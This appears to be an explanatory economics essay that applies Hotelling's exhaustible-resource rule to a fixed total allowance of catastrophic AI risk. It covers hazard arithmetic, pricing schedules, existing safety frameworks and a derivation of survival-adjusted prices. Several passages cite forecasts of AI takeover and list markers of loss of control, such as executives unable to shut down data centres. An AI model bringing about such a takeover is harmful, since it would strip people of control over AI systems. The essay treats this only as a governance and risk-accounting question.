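# Hotelling's rule for a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk

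## What a fixed allowance of catastrophic risk is

A fixed allowance of catastrophic risk is a limit on the total chance of disaster that a society will ever accept from a technology. For artificial intelligence, the disaster is usually an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, and the limit covers every model that anybody trains or runs from the day the allowance begins until the danger is over. A planner with such a limit has to decide when to use it. For example, a company may want to release a model now that would bring large benefits and use up a tenth of the allowance. A better model, about as dangerous, may be available in three years. Approving the first leaves less of the allowance for the second, so the first model's benefits have to exceed those of the best later use of the same risk.

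The American economist Harold Hotelling studied this problem for mines in 1931. He asked how fast a mine's owner should dig when the ore is finite and each ton sold now leaves one less to sell later. He found that, along the best path, the price of ore minus the extraction cost must rise at the rate of interest. Otherwise, the owner would gain by moving some of the digging to another year.

The parts of the mine example carry over fairly directly. The allowance corresponds to the ore, and the regulator to the mine's owner. Releasing a model, or keeping one in operation, corresponds to digging, and the amount of the allowance it uses up is its draw. AI companies correspond to the mine's customers, since they want units of risk that they can turn into products. The analogy is weak in one respect, because an owner who closes a mine keeps the remaining ore, while a regulator who blocks every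 new release still loses a little of the allowance each month to the models already in use. No published work appears to apply Hotelling's rule to AI risk, so this correspondence is derived from sources that cover its parts separately.

### The units

An allowance must be measured in a unit that can be added up, and the probabilities of successive risks can't simply be added. A person playing Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, runs a one-in-six risk on every pull. The chance of dying within seven pulls is 72 percent, not the 117 percent that adding the risks would give, because the later pulls matter only if the player has survived the earlier ones.

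The remedy is to count hazard. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet, and cumulative hazard is that rate added up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of rules for slowing AI development, gives an example: a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent. In each short stretch of time, the chance of still being alive shrinks by a fraction equal to the hazard in that stretch. Multiplying these reductions together leaves a survival chance of e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. The probability of catastrophe, P, is therefore 1 − e^(−H), so H = −ln(1 − P). Each pull of the revolver adds 0.182 to the cumulative hazard, seven pulls add 1.28, and 1 − e^(−1.28) gives back the 72 percent.

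A 40 percent probability of catastrophe leaves a survival chance of 0.60, which converts to −ln 0.60 = 0.51 units. A 75 percent probability leaves 0.25, which converts to −ln 0.25 = 1.39 units. We call a hundredth of a unit a point, because it is close to a percentage point of probability as long as the total is small.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
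| 10% | 0.105 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 28.8 |
| 40% | 0.511 | 51.1 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 138.6 |

The two scales diverge at higher risks. A 75 percent risk is a little less than double a 40 percent risk, but it takes 2.7 times as many points.

Hazard comes from two sources, a distinction that Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it grows with time. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the capability gained. As an invented example, if today's best model uses 0.2 points of the allowance for each month in service, a year of service uses 2.4 points. Moving to its successor might use 3 points, whether the company takes two months or two years. Delay by itself therefore wastes the allowance, since it adds months of state hazard without reducing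 step hazard. Delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to make later models safer.

The other two quantities come from the economics of the mine. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion study of competition between laboratories, assumes 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a $100 benefit ten years from now counts as $74 today.

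The price of risk is the benefit per point that a release must yield at a given date to justify the risk it uses. At an illustrative price of $20 billion a point, a release that uses half a point must bring at least $10 billion of benefit. Economists call the price of risk a shadow price because no market sets it. Part of it is the value of survival, which reflects what a catastrophe would destroy and which a sensible planner would charge even without an allowance. The rest is the scarcity rent, which exists only because the allowance is limited. If the value of survival were $15 billion a point, the scarcity rent would be $5 billion. At a high enough price, called the cut-off price, no further risk is worth taking.

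### A numerical example

The figures of 40 and 75 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's preferred regime is a maximum risk threshold. Several outside assessors, each with the access of an employee, would estimate how much existential risk a company will incur over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average under a limit, for example 1 percent a month.

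In the group's hypothetical case, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the regime in place and the United States still ahead of China, that chance falls to around 40 percent. Three frontier companies share the risk, averaging roughly 1 percent a month each.

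The figure of "roughly 1 percent" a month per company fits the 40 percent total only if the regime adds almost no time. Forty percent is 51 points, which three companies using 1 point a month each would use up in 17 months, close to the 18 months of the full-speed sprint. But the regime works partly by slowing companies down, and the AI Futures Project estimates that domestic rules could add at most a year or so before China caught up. If the same development took 30 months, 1 point a month each would add up to 90 points, a 59 percent chance of takeover. Holding the total at 40 percent would then require an average of 0.57 points a month each, so "roughly 1 percent" is nearly twice too high for a regime that uses the whole year.

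Gan fits the same case to the longer timetable. His model represents the regime as an initial 12-month pause, during which safety research continues and the stock of compute stays constant. The pause adds 1.8 points of hazard, because deployed models are still dangerous, but the knowledge gained cuts later hazard from 139 points to 49. The total is again 51. This does not independently support the 40 percent figure, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research (each month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard) to reproduce it.

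The 75 percent is even less certain. The AI Futures Project offers it "for the sake of example" and says it is very uncertain about how hard alignment will be. Gan sets it beside a 25 percent forecast of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also treats 75 percent as the top of a range and runs 25 percent too. When Gan's study of competition starts from 25 percent, with the same 63 percent cut in cumulative hazard, the regime lowers the risk to 10 percent, compared with 40 percent when it starts from 75. Spread over 18 months, the 10 percent is about 0.2 percentage points per company per month. The size of any sensible allowance therefore depends heavily on a starting estimate that nobody can yet test.

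An allowance also needs an agreed point at which a catastrophe counts as having happened. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover would involve many steps. Its early markers include a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one is more than a billion people dead. The marker has to be chosen before the accounting starts, because an earlier one is easier to reach, so every release uses more of the allowance.

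### Why a monthly ceiling is a different thing

A monthly ceiling limits the hazard in each month but not the total, and companies can't save unused risk for later months. Under a ceiling of 1 point a month per company, three companies could use 360 points in ten years, which is a 97 percent chance of catastrophe. A fourth company could add another point a month without breaking the rule. A ceiling limits the total only if there is also an end date and a fixed number of companies, and even then the limit can be loose. In Gan's scenario the ceiling is 4.92 points a month for the three companies together, over at most 30 months. Companies that ran at the ceiling throughout would use 148 points, more than the 139 they would use in an unregulated sprint.

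They stay below the ceiling until month 13 because danger in the scenario is so uneven. At full speed, the hazard rises from about half a point a month at the start to 120 points a month at the end, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. Before month 13, most of each month's permitted risk goes unused and lapses. Under an allowance, the unused points would remain available for the dangerous final months, and a regulator would have to decide how many to save for them.

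The AI Futures Project comes close to that decision. It observes that the early stages would probably carry less risk than the later ones, and concludes that the monthly maximum should be above the 1 percent average. This reasoning makes sense only if there is a limit on the total. If 40 percent is the most that anyone may accept, the allowance is 51 points, and any schedule that sums to 51 is permitted, such as 3 points a month for 17 months, or 1 point a month for a year followed by 6.5 a month for half a year. A regulator who raises the monthly maximum without tracking the sum no longer enforces the total limit from which the maximum was derived.

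The ceiling still has advantages. It stops a company from taking 40 points in a single month, which an allowance alone would permit. It also lets the regulator rule on the first month of the takeoff without first forecasting the whole takeoff. The AI Futures Project treats the 40 percent as adjustable. It suggests setting the target at whatever the United States could achieve alone, then tightening it if China regulates too and relaxing it if China speeds up. Turning that target into an allowance would require a further commitment to stop once the points are used up.

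### An early proposal for a fixed total

In 2016 a contributor to an online forum proposed such a scheme, called "risk contracts", which would work like permits to emit carbon dioxide. Anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world if they first bought enough of the global risk budget to cover it. Everyone would start with an equal share of the budget. The proposer's example gave each living person a probability of 10^(−15), which adds up to less than one chance in 100,000 for a population of about 7.4 billion. Sellers would have to deduct from their own budget the chance that the buyer would break the terms, and could not sell to that buyer if they had too little budget to cover that chance.

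The proposer had AI in mind, in particular systems that build their own successors. Each system would give its successor only a fraction of its own risk budget. If every unit of safety work halves the risk, each generation needs a little more work than the one before, and the total work grows with the square of the number of generations.

Critics in the discussion objected that carbon emissions are easy to measure but the chance of destroying the world is not. The proposer answered that upper bounds would be enough, as when rocket engineers calculate failure rates to decide how many spare components to install. Engineers can do this because they have seen many components fail. An upper bound on a danger that nobody has observed is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. One critic pointed to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed even though its risk models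 had looked sound.

Another critic asked where the budget comes from. Whoever sets it presumably weighs harms and benefits, so the critic suggested doing that for each decision and dropping the budget. The proposer's reply is the better argument for a fixed total. Many people act separately, and each may accept a one-in-a-thousand risk to everybody for a large private gain, so a shared total is needed to limit them all. Others complained that the scheme added probabilities it should have multiplied, which counting in hazard corrects. The complaint that surviving a risk restores the budget is harder to dismiss.

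### What existing limits restrict

Most of the limits that AI companies have adopted are set in terms of capability rather than risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. New legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which the company must add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these the most common type of threshold for biological risks in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), and defends them as a compromise because they are easier to measure than risk itself. But a company that sets a capability threshold has still chosen a tolerable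 level of risk, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points out, even if it never writes the number down.

Risk thresholds are more direct. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as explicit limits on the estimated risk from deploying a model or system, and as hard to implement for now. They too apply to one deployment at a time. Ten releases that each draw 0.9 points would all pass a limit of 1 point per release, but together they would use 9 points.

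Older industries limit risk per unit of time. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends the same form of limit for AI, expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. Limiting the rate suits accidents that a society can survive and learn from. Total risk can still grow with the number of aircraft or the age of the plant, which regulators accept.

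Some AI companies measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Under a fixed allowance, the risk from the rival's model would instead use up part of the total, leaving less for every company.

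The phrase "risk budget" appears in the technical literature with a different meaning. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines the budget as the sum of the maximum risks permitted for a system's datasets, hardware and models. The system must stay within this budget at every instant, but using the full budget one day does not reduce what is available the next.

No laboratory or government appears to have adopted a lifetime total, though an unpublished one could exist. Ziosi and colleagues discuss acceptance criteria based on capability thresholds, rates and marginal baselines, none of which is a total that a company can use up. Six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. The nearest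 public figure is the AI Futures Project's 40 percent, an estimate of what one regime could achieve while a rival is catching up.

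## Why the price of risk rises at the discount rate

Suppose a regulator has to divide a fixed allowance of risk between this year and next. Projects differ in how much benefit they bring per point of risk, so the regulator starts with the best in each year and works down the list. The last project approved this year brings $50 billion a point, and the last one approved next year will bring $60 billion a point. At a discount rate of 5 percent, next year's $60 billion is worth $57.1 billion today, so the regulator could do better by taking a little risk away from this year's weakest project and using it next year. The gain is $7.1 billion per point moved, and the total risk stays the same.

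The gain shrinks as the regulator moves more risk from this year to next. The regulator cuts this year's weakest projects first, so the weakest one left brings more than $50 billion per point of risk. Next year's list adds weaker projects, so its last one brings less than $60 billion. If the value of the last project changes equally fast in both years, the gain from moving more risk reaches zero when this year's last project brings $53.7 billion a point and next year's brings $56.3 billion, which is 5 percent more. If the regulator went further, it would gain by moving risk back.

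The same reasoning applies to any two years in which the regulator approves a project. Under the best plan, the price of risk, which is the last approved project's benefit per point, must therefore rise by 5 percent a year.

This argument leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do. It treats points of risk like permits, as if the only loss from using one were the chance to use it later, so the whole price of risk is scarcity rent. Counting the harm adds the value of survival to the price, and that part need not grow at the discount rate.

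### An asset that pays nothing until somebody uses it

Hotelling (1931) reached this result for mines in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*. Gaudet (2007), in *Natural Resource Economics under the Rule of Hotelling*, explains it by comparing ore with other assets. A machine produces goods, loses value as it wears out, and may rise or fall in price. Ore in the ground produces nothing and, in the simplest case, does not deteriorate, so its owner gains only if its net price (its price minus the cost of digging it up) rises. If the net price rises more slowly than the rate of interest, the owner does better to sell the ore and buy a bond, and if it rises faster, the owner does better to keep the ore. Investors will therefore hold both ore and bonds only if the net price rises at exactly the rate of interest.

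An unused point of risk is an asset that brings no benefit while the regulator holds it and neither grows nor decays. Models already in service use up some points each month. If that loss is the same however many points remain, it shrinks the allowance and raises the price at every date, but a point saved today is still a whole point next year, so the price still rises at the discount rate. If 2 percent of unused points instead disappeared each year, the price would have to rise at the discount rate plus 2 percent to make saving worthwhile.

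Before Hotelling, Gray (1914) examined in *Rent under the Assumption of Exhaustibility* how the interest rate affects how intensively an owner uses land or a mine that can run out. Gray considered a single owner who takes the price of ore as given. *Reconciling Gray and Hotelling* points out that Gray's work also allowed for differences between deposits and for fixed costs that a firm carries from one period to the next. Hotelling asked how the price itself must move when every owner faces the same choice. A regulator who sets one price of risk for all companies faces Hotelling's question.

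Hotelling's 1931 article does not cite Gray. In a progress report of December 1924, ten years after Gray's article, Hotelling called the economics of exhaustible assets "what seems to be a virgin field". Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, found this report in his archive. Historians have often read the 1931 article as an answer to the American conservation movement, which wanted the government to slow the use of natural resources. Gaudet gives this as one of Hotelling's two motives. Missemer and colleagues instead trace the work to accounting and the valuation of assets. Hotelling's drafts from 1924 already contain the condition that a mine's total output over its life equals the amount in the mine. As late as December 1929, his drafts of the introduction still did not mention conservation.

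Hotelling's rule is relevant to risk because it assumes little about geology. Hotelling stated it for any asset with a finite and known supply, and dealt separately with complications such as the uneven location of ore. A fixed allowance of risk is finite by definition, but it is less clear whether the supply is known, because a regulator can set the number of points but can only estimate how many each release uses.

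### The derivation

Let q(t) be the draw at time t, in points a year, and let B(q) be the yearly benefit that society gets from using risk at that rate. The best projects come first, so each extra point adds less than the one before. Economists call the benefit of one extra point the marginal benefit, written B′(q), and here it falls as q rises. With a discount rate r and an allowance of A points, the regulator chooses the path of draws that maximises

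∫ e^(−rt) B(q(t)) dt, subject to ∫ q(t) dt ≤ A.

The first integral adds up benefits over all dates after discounting each to the present. The second adds up the draws.

The standard method is to replace the limit with a charge. The regulator pays λ₀ for every point it uses, whatever the date, and receives λ₀ for every point of the allowance. It then maximises

∫ [e^(−rt) B(q(t)) − λ₀ q(t)] dt + λ₀ A.

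Mathematicians call the charge a Lagrange multiplier. Its size has to be such that the regulator, when paying it, chooses to use exactly A points in total. The advantage of the charge is that the regulator can now consider each date separately, since the effect of a draw on every other date is already in λ₀. At any date with a positive draw, the best q is the one at which a further point would add as much discounted benefit as it costs:

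e^(−rt) B′(q(t)) = λ₀.

There is a single λ₀, with no date attached, because a point used in year 1 reduces the allowance by exactly as much as a point used in year 10. The marginal benefit, discounted to the present, must therefore be the same at every date. Multiplying both sides by e^(rt) gives the price of risk at time t:

B′(q(t)) = λ₀ e^(rt).

The price starts at λ₀ and grows at the discount rate r. The regulator approves nothing at dates when even the best project brings less than λ₀ e^(rt) per point. If companies would use fewer than A points even without a price, λ₀ is zero and the allowance has no effect.

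Under a monthly ceiling, each month has its own limit and therefore its own multiplier, so nothing connects one month's price to the next. The price could be zero for a year while companies stay under the ceiling, then jump when they reach it.

### Where the price starts

The derivation gives the growth rate of the price but not its starting level, which depends on the size of the allowance and on the demand for risk, meaning how much risk companies would draw at each price. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) makes the same distinction for Hotelling's mine, where the rule determines how fast the owner's profit per ton grows and the stock determines its level.

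In an invented example, the allowance is 1 point of risk. The marginal benefit of risk in a year starts at $100 billion a point and falls in a straight line to zero at 0.2 points a year, so B′(q) = 100 − 500q in billions of dollars. If a company's gain matches society's, companies that face a price of p billion dollars a point will draw 0.2 × (1 − p/100) points a year.

Without a price on risk, companies use it as long as it brings any benefit. They use 0.2 points a year, so the allowance runs out in 5 years. The least valuable projects in each of those years are almost worthless, while from year 5 onwards the regulator has to refuse projects that would bring $100 billion per point of risk.

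Now let the regulator charge a price that rises at 5 percent a year. Draws stop at the cut-off price, which here is $100 billion a point. If the price reaches that level after T years, it must have started at 100 × e^(−rT), and the total draw along the way is

0.2 × [T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r].

Setting this equal to 1 point and solving numerically gives T of about 16.0 years and a starting price of $44.9 billion a point.

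| Year | Price ($ billion a point) | Draw (points a year) | Allowance left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9 | 0.110 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 57.6 | 0.085 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 74.0 | 0.052 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 95.0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 16.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies use about half of the allowance in the first five years and 84 percent in the first ten. They use less each year because the rising price excludes more projects.

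The allowance has to run out at the moment when the price reaches the cut-off. Suppose the regulator starts at $40 billion a point. Companies then use the allowance too quickly, and it runs out after 10.6 years, when the price is $67.9 billion. The regulator has to turn away projects that would bring up to $100 billion a point, although it has just approved others that brought $68 billion. If it starts at $50 billion, the price reaches the cut-off after 13.9 years with 0.23 points still unused, which companies would have used at a lower price. Only a starting price of $44.9 billion avoids both mistakes.

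Some kinds of demand have no cut-off price. If the marginal benefit of risk doubles every time the amount used each year halves, some small use is worthwhile however high the price. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the best plan is then to use 5 percent of the remaining allowance each year, so annual use keeps shrinking but the allowance never runs out.

Hotelling remarked that, for any proposed rate of production, somebody will point to the eventual exhaustion of the resource and urge more delay. In this example, leaving any points unused forever would be a mistake, since an unused point brings no benefit. With real catastrophic risk, it may be right to leave some unused because of the harm this calculation omits.

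Five years of unpriced use yields benefits worth $44.2 billion in present value. The best path, which follows the rule, yields $60.8 billion from the same total risk, 37 percent more. But a regulator who allowed 0.083 points a year for 12 years, taking the best projects each year, would get $59.5 billion, or 98 percent of the maximum. In this example, most of the gain comes from refusing the nearly worthless projects early on, and the exact shape of the path matters much less.

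### What changes the starting price

Changing the allowance or the discount rate changes the starting price in ways that are easy to confuse.

| Discount rate | Allowance (points) | Starting price ($ billion a point) | Starting draw (points a year) | Years until exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 58.0 | 0.084 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 44.9 | 0.110 | 16.0 |
| 5% | 2 | 30.2 | 0.140 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 30.2 | 0.140 | 12.0 |

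A larger allowance lowers the starting price, but the price still grows at 5 percent. A higher discount rate also lowers the starting price, because the regulator cares less about later projects and lets companies draw more of the allowance early. The price then grows faster. At a 10 percent discount rate, it is lower than at 5 percent for the first eight years and higher afterwards.

The growth matters more the longer the dangerous period lasts. At the 3 percent a year that Gan assumes, the price of risk doubles in 23 years. Over the 30 months of Gan's timetable for the AI Futures Project's case, it rises by less than 8 percent. With so short a period, a regulator could almost ignore discounting and aim for the same benefit per point of risk in every month. It would still have to set the right starting price, because starting at half the correct price is a far larger error than ignoring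 the later rise.

Demand may also grow, for example because later models bring more benefit for the same danger. If the benefit of risk at every level of draw rises by 3 percent a year, the price still grows at 5 percent, but it now starts at $61.7 billion a point. The starting draw falls from 0.110 to 0.077 points a year, and the allowance lasts 24 years instead of 16, because the regulator saves more of it for better projects later. If benefits rose by 5 percent a year or faster, there would be no best plan, because the regulator could improve any schedule by spreading the draws more thinly and further into the future.

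### The general condition for waiting

Tannira and Bettencourt treat Hotelling's rule as one case of a condition that also covers when people should retire and when animals should start to breed. In each case, a reward grows if one waits, while a discount reduces its value. Under their condition, one should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. A reward that grows by the same amount each year has a growth rate of one divided by its age, which is 10 percent at age 10 and 5 percent at age 20, so someone who discounts at 5 percent should collect it after 20 years.

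A single reward has one best date, but a regulator can use an allowance in small amounts, and each extra amount used in the same year is worth less. Tannira and Bettencourt handle this case by moving one small unit from one date to another, as in the two-year example above. If no such move can improve the total benefit, the value of a unit held back must grow at the discount rate at every date. In general, that growth includes any growth of the stock itself, as with savings that earn interest. Ore and risk allowances don't grow, so their price must rise at the full discount rate.

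The regulator spreads the allowance over time because each additional point of risk used in a year brings less benefit. If every point brought the same benefit, no matter how many points companies used in a year, the regulator would use the whole allowance at the most valuable moment. Real releases use risk in lumps rather than in small amounts, which affects which releases pass but not the logic of the price.

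Economists had already found this common structure within their own field. Cairns and Davis (2015) grouped several natural-resource problems as "r-percent rules", in which an owner compares all the gains from delaying an irreversible action with the interest rate. Tannira and Bettencourt extend the comparison to biology, psychology and machine learning. They also show that slower growth in rewards has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting. In the example with growing demand, companies facing benefits that grow at 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent draw exactly what they would with constant benefits and a discount rate of 2 percent.

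### Welfare or money

The right discount rate depends on whether the regulator counts benefits in welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, or in money. The two need different rates because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If people will be richer in ten years, a dollar will add less welfare then than now, so even a regulator who cared equally about people at all dates would discount future dollars.

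The rate for welfare is the pure rate of time preference, ρ, which measures how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. The rate for money adds a term for growing wealth:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1.5, a 1 percent rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 1.5 percent. Tannira and Bettencourt find the same sum in the standard economic model of saving, where the return on capital after depreciation equals the pure rate of time preference plus ηg along the best path.

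If ρ is 1 percent, η is 1.5 and g is 2 percent, the money rate is 4 percent. Over ten years, the price of risk then rises by 49 percent in dollars but by only 11 percent in welfare. The two figures are consistent because the welfare value of a dollar falls by 26 percent over the same decade. A regulator can use either rate if it measures benefits in the matching unit.

Applying the money rate to benefits measured in welfare distorts the price schedule. Suppose the benefits in the earlier example were in units of welfare rather than billions of dollars. At the correct rate of 1 percent, the price would start at 71.6 units a point and the allowance would last 33 years. If a regulator mistakenly used the money rate of 4 percent, the price would start at 49.3 units and the allowance would run out in less than 18 years.

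The mistake is easy to make with medical benefits. An extra year of healthy life is a gain in welfare, and people tend to pay more for one as they grow richer. An analyst who values every future year of life at today's dollar figure and then discounts those dollars at 4 percent has used the growth of wealth to reduce the value of future patients' health, but has ignored that the same growth raises the dollar value of that health.

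AI could widen the gap between the two rates. If AI made consumption grow by 10 percent a year, the money rate in this illustration would be 16 percent, and the dollar price of risk would double about every four years, while the welfare price would still rise by 1 percent a year.

### An owner who does not care when to dig

Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, argue that economists can't derive the rule from a mine owner's choices. They consider a company too small to affect the price of ore. If the price rises more slowly than the interest rate, the company wants to sell everything immediately. If it rises faster, the company wants to keep everything until the end. If it rises at exactly the interest rate, every schedule is equally profitable. They object that an economy needs ore every year, but sellers in this account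 have no reason to supply it in any particular year. They also object that the account leaves out buyers.

Demand from AI companies determines how many permits are sold each year, even though nothing determines which holders sell them. Suppose the regulator divides its 1-point allowance into permits and gives them to a thousand holders, who can sell them to AI companies at any time. If the price starts at $44.9 billion a point and rises at the discount rate, no individual holder cares when to sell. At $44.9 billion, AI companies want to buy 0.110 points a year. If the holders together offered 0.15 points a year, the price would have to fall to $25 billion a point to attract enough buyers. Waiting would then be more profitable than selling, so some holders would withdraw their permits until the amount offered fell back to 0.110 points a year.

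Hotelling's rule also determines how total annual draws change. The price per point has to rise by about $2.2 billion in the first year, and in this example a $5 billion rise reduces demand by 0.01 points a year. Annual draws therefore fall at first by about 0.0045 points each year.

Khabarov and colleagues are right about one company facing given prices, but a regulator planning the whole schedule has a single best path, because putting more draws in one year lowers the benefit of each. This is why unpriced use yields $44.2 billion and the best path yields $60.8 billion.

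Their argument does identify a weakness in permits, which is that holders have to forecast prices correctly years ahead. If they overestimate later demand, they hold back too many permits, and today's price is too high until they notice. They get no early warning from their own accounts, because every schedule for using or selling permits looks equally profitable at the prices they expect. A regulator that sets the price directly does not rely on holders' forecasts, but it needs a forecast of its own.

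Khabarov and colleagues also criticise the version with a planner. They accept that the multiplier on a fixed stock rises exponentially, even in a fuller model of the economy that Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published in 1974. But they conclude that this multiplier, the shadow price, has "no economic meaning", because the planner can never buy more of the stock and so nobody ever pays the price.

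The price of risk is useful even if nobody can buy a larger allowance. A company can reduce its release's draw on the allowance by spending more on safeguards. At $44.9 billion a point, safeguards that cut the draw by 0.1 points are worth up to $4.5 billion, because another project can use the points saved. A regulator can also use the price to judge each release on its own, without recalculating the whole schedule.

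Their remaining criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Hotelling's planner takes the demand curve as given, although the planner's own decisions shape the economy that creates that demand. This matters more for AI than for copper. A model approved this year may speed up research, make its users richer and change what the next model is worth, so the demand for risk in 2035 depends on what regulators approve in 2027. The price still rises at the discount rate if the regulator counts these later effects as part of a release's benefit. But the starting price of $44.9 billion came from an invented demand curve, and a real regulator would have to estimate one for technologies that do not exist yet.

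## The cost of catastrophe and the cost of scarcity

Extracting ore harms nobody, but using a point of risk may kill everyone and so eliminate all the benefits that the regulator hoped to approve later. A price that rises at the discount rate and reflects only scarcity is therefore too low. To correct it, the regulator has to count each year's benefits only in the futures where people are alive to enjoy them.

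### Adding survival to the problem

Write h(t) for the hazard rate and H(t) for the cumulative hazard up to time t, so that the chance of being alive then is e^(−H(t)). Let u(h, t) be the welfare of a year in which society accepts a hazard rate h. It rises with h, because more dangerous AI systems also bring benefits, and it is zero after a catastrophe. With an allowance of A units, the regulator maximises

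∫ e^(−ρt − H(t)) u(h(t), t) dt, subject to H(t) ≤ A at every date.

Without the limit, this is a standard objective in the economics of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it to study whether faster technological progress makes humanity safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses it to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

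Suppose the regulator permits a small extra hazard ε at time t and leaves all later hazard rates alone. People gain some welfare at once. But the chance of being alive at every later date falls by the fraction ε, so society loses that fraction of everything it expected from the future. For people alive at time t, the future is worth

V(t) = ∫ e^(−ρ(s−t) − (H(s) − H(t))) u(h(s), s) ds,

where the integral runs over all dates s after t. This is the value of survival for a whole unit of hazard, and a point costs a hundredth of it. The extra hazard also uses up ε of the allowance. If κ is today's value of one more unit of allowance, then on the best path the gain from the last bit of hazard equals the two losses:

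e^(−ρt − H(t)) ∂u/∂h = e^(−ρt − H(t)) V(t) + κ.

Dividing by the discount and survival factors gives the price of risk for people alive at time t:

∂u/∂h = V(t) + κ e^(ρt + H(t)).

The first term is the value of survival, and the second is the scarcity rent. If a catastrophe did no harm and the total hazard were small, only κe^(ρt) would remain, which is Hotelling's rule with κ in place of λ₀.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has no allowance, so its price of risk is V(t) alone. They show that V changes over time according to

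dV/dt = (ρ + h)V − u.

The general solution of this equation contains an extra term that grows at the rate ρ + h. Requiring the discounted value of survival to shrink to zero in the distant future rules out this term, which is correct for a planner who faces no limit on total risk. When the allowance binds, the term returns as the scarcity rent.

The total price of risk, P, obeys the same equation, so it grows at the rate ρ + h − u/P. The u/P term, which is absent for ore, appears because postponing a catastrophe by a year lets everybody live that year. If welfare were constant and there were no hazard, V would equal u/ρ and would not grow, because the extra year of life would be the entire reward for waiting.

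### Why the rent rises faster for survivors

If society survives to time t, the scarcity rent is κe^(ρt + H(t)), which grows at the discount rate plus the current hazard rate. To value this rent from the start, the regulator must multiply it by the probability of surviving to time t, e^(−H(t)). The result is κe^(ρt), which grows at the discount rate alone.

The difference is the same as between a safe bond and one that may default. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe over the next year. A point saved for next year is worthless if the catastrophe happens, so in the other 80 percent of cases it has to be worth 25 percent more than a point used today to break even, before any discounting.

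Three companies that each run a risk of 1 percent a month together add 36 percentage points a year to the cumulative hazard, and the correction raises the growth rate of the rent by the same amount. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the rent grows at a continuously compounded rate of 39 percent a year, or 48 percent over twelve months. A regulator who used the discount rate alone would raise the rent by 3 percent.

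In the earlier example of a 1-point allowance that lasts 16 years, the correction starts at 0.11 percentage points a year, when companies draw most, and then shrinks to nothing. The regulator can ignore a correction this small when the discount rate is 5 percent. Because H can never exceed A, the correction can multiply the rent by at most e^0.51, or 1.67, over the whole life of a 51-point allowance. The limit is 1.11 for 10 points and 1.01 for 1 point. The correction is large only if society accepts a large total risk and uses it quickly.

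### Two growth rates in one price

The value of survival and the scarcity rent usually grow at different rates, so the total price grows at neither rate. Suppose the price of risk starts at 100, made up of 80 for the value of survival, growing at 2 percent a year, and 20 for rent, growing at 5 percent. The total initially grows at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 percent a year.

| Year | Value of survival | Scarcity rent | Total price | Growth of the total (% a year) |
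|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 97.7 | 33.0 | 130.7 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 119.3 | 54.4 | 173.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 217.5 | 243.6 | 461.1 | 3.6 |

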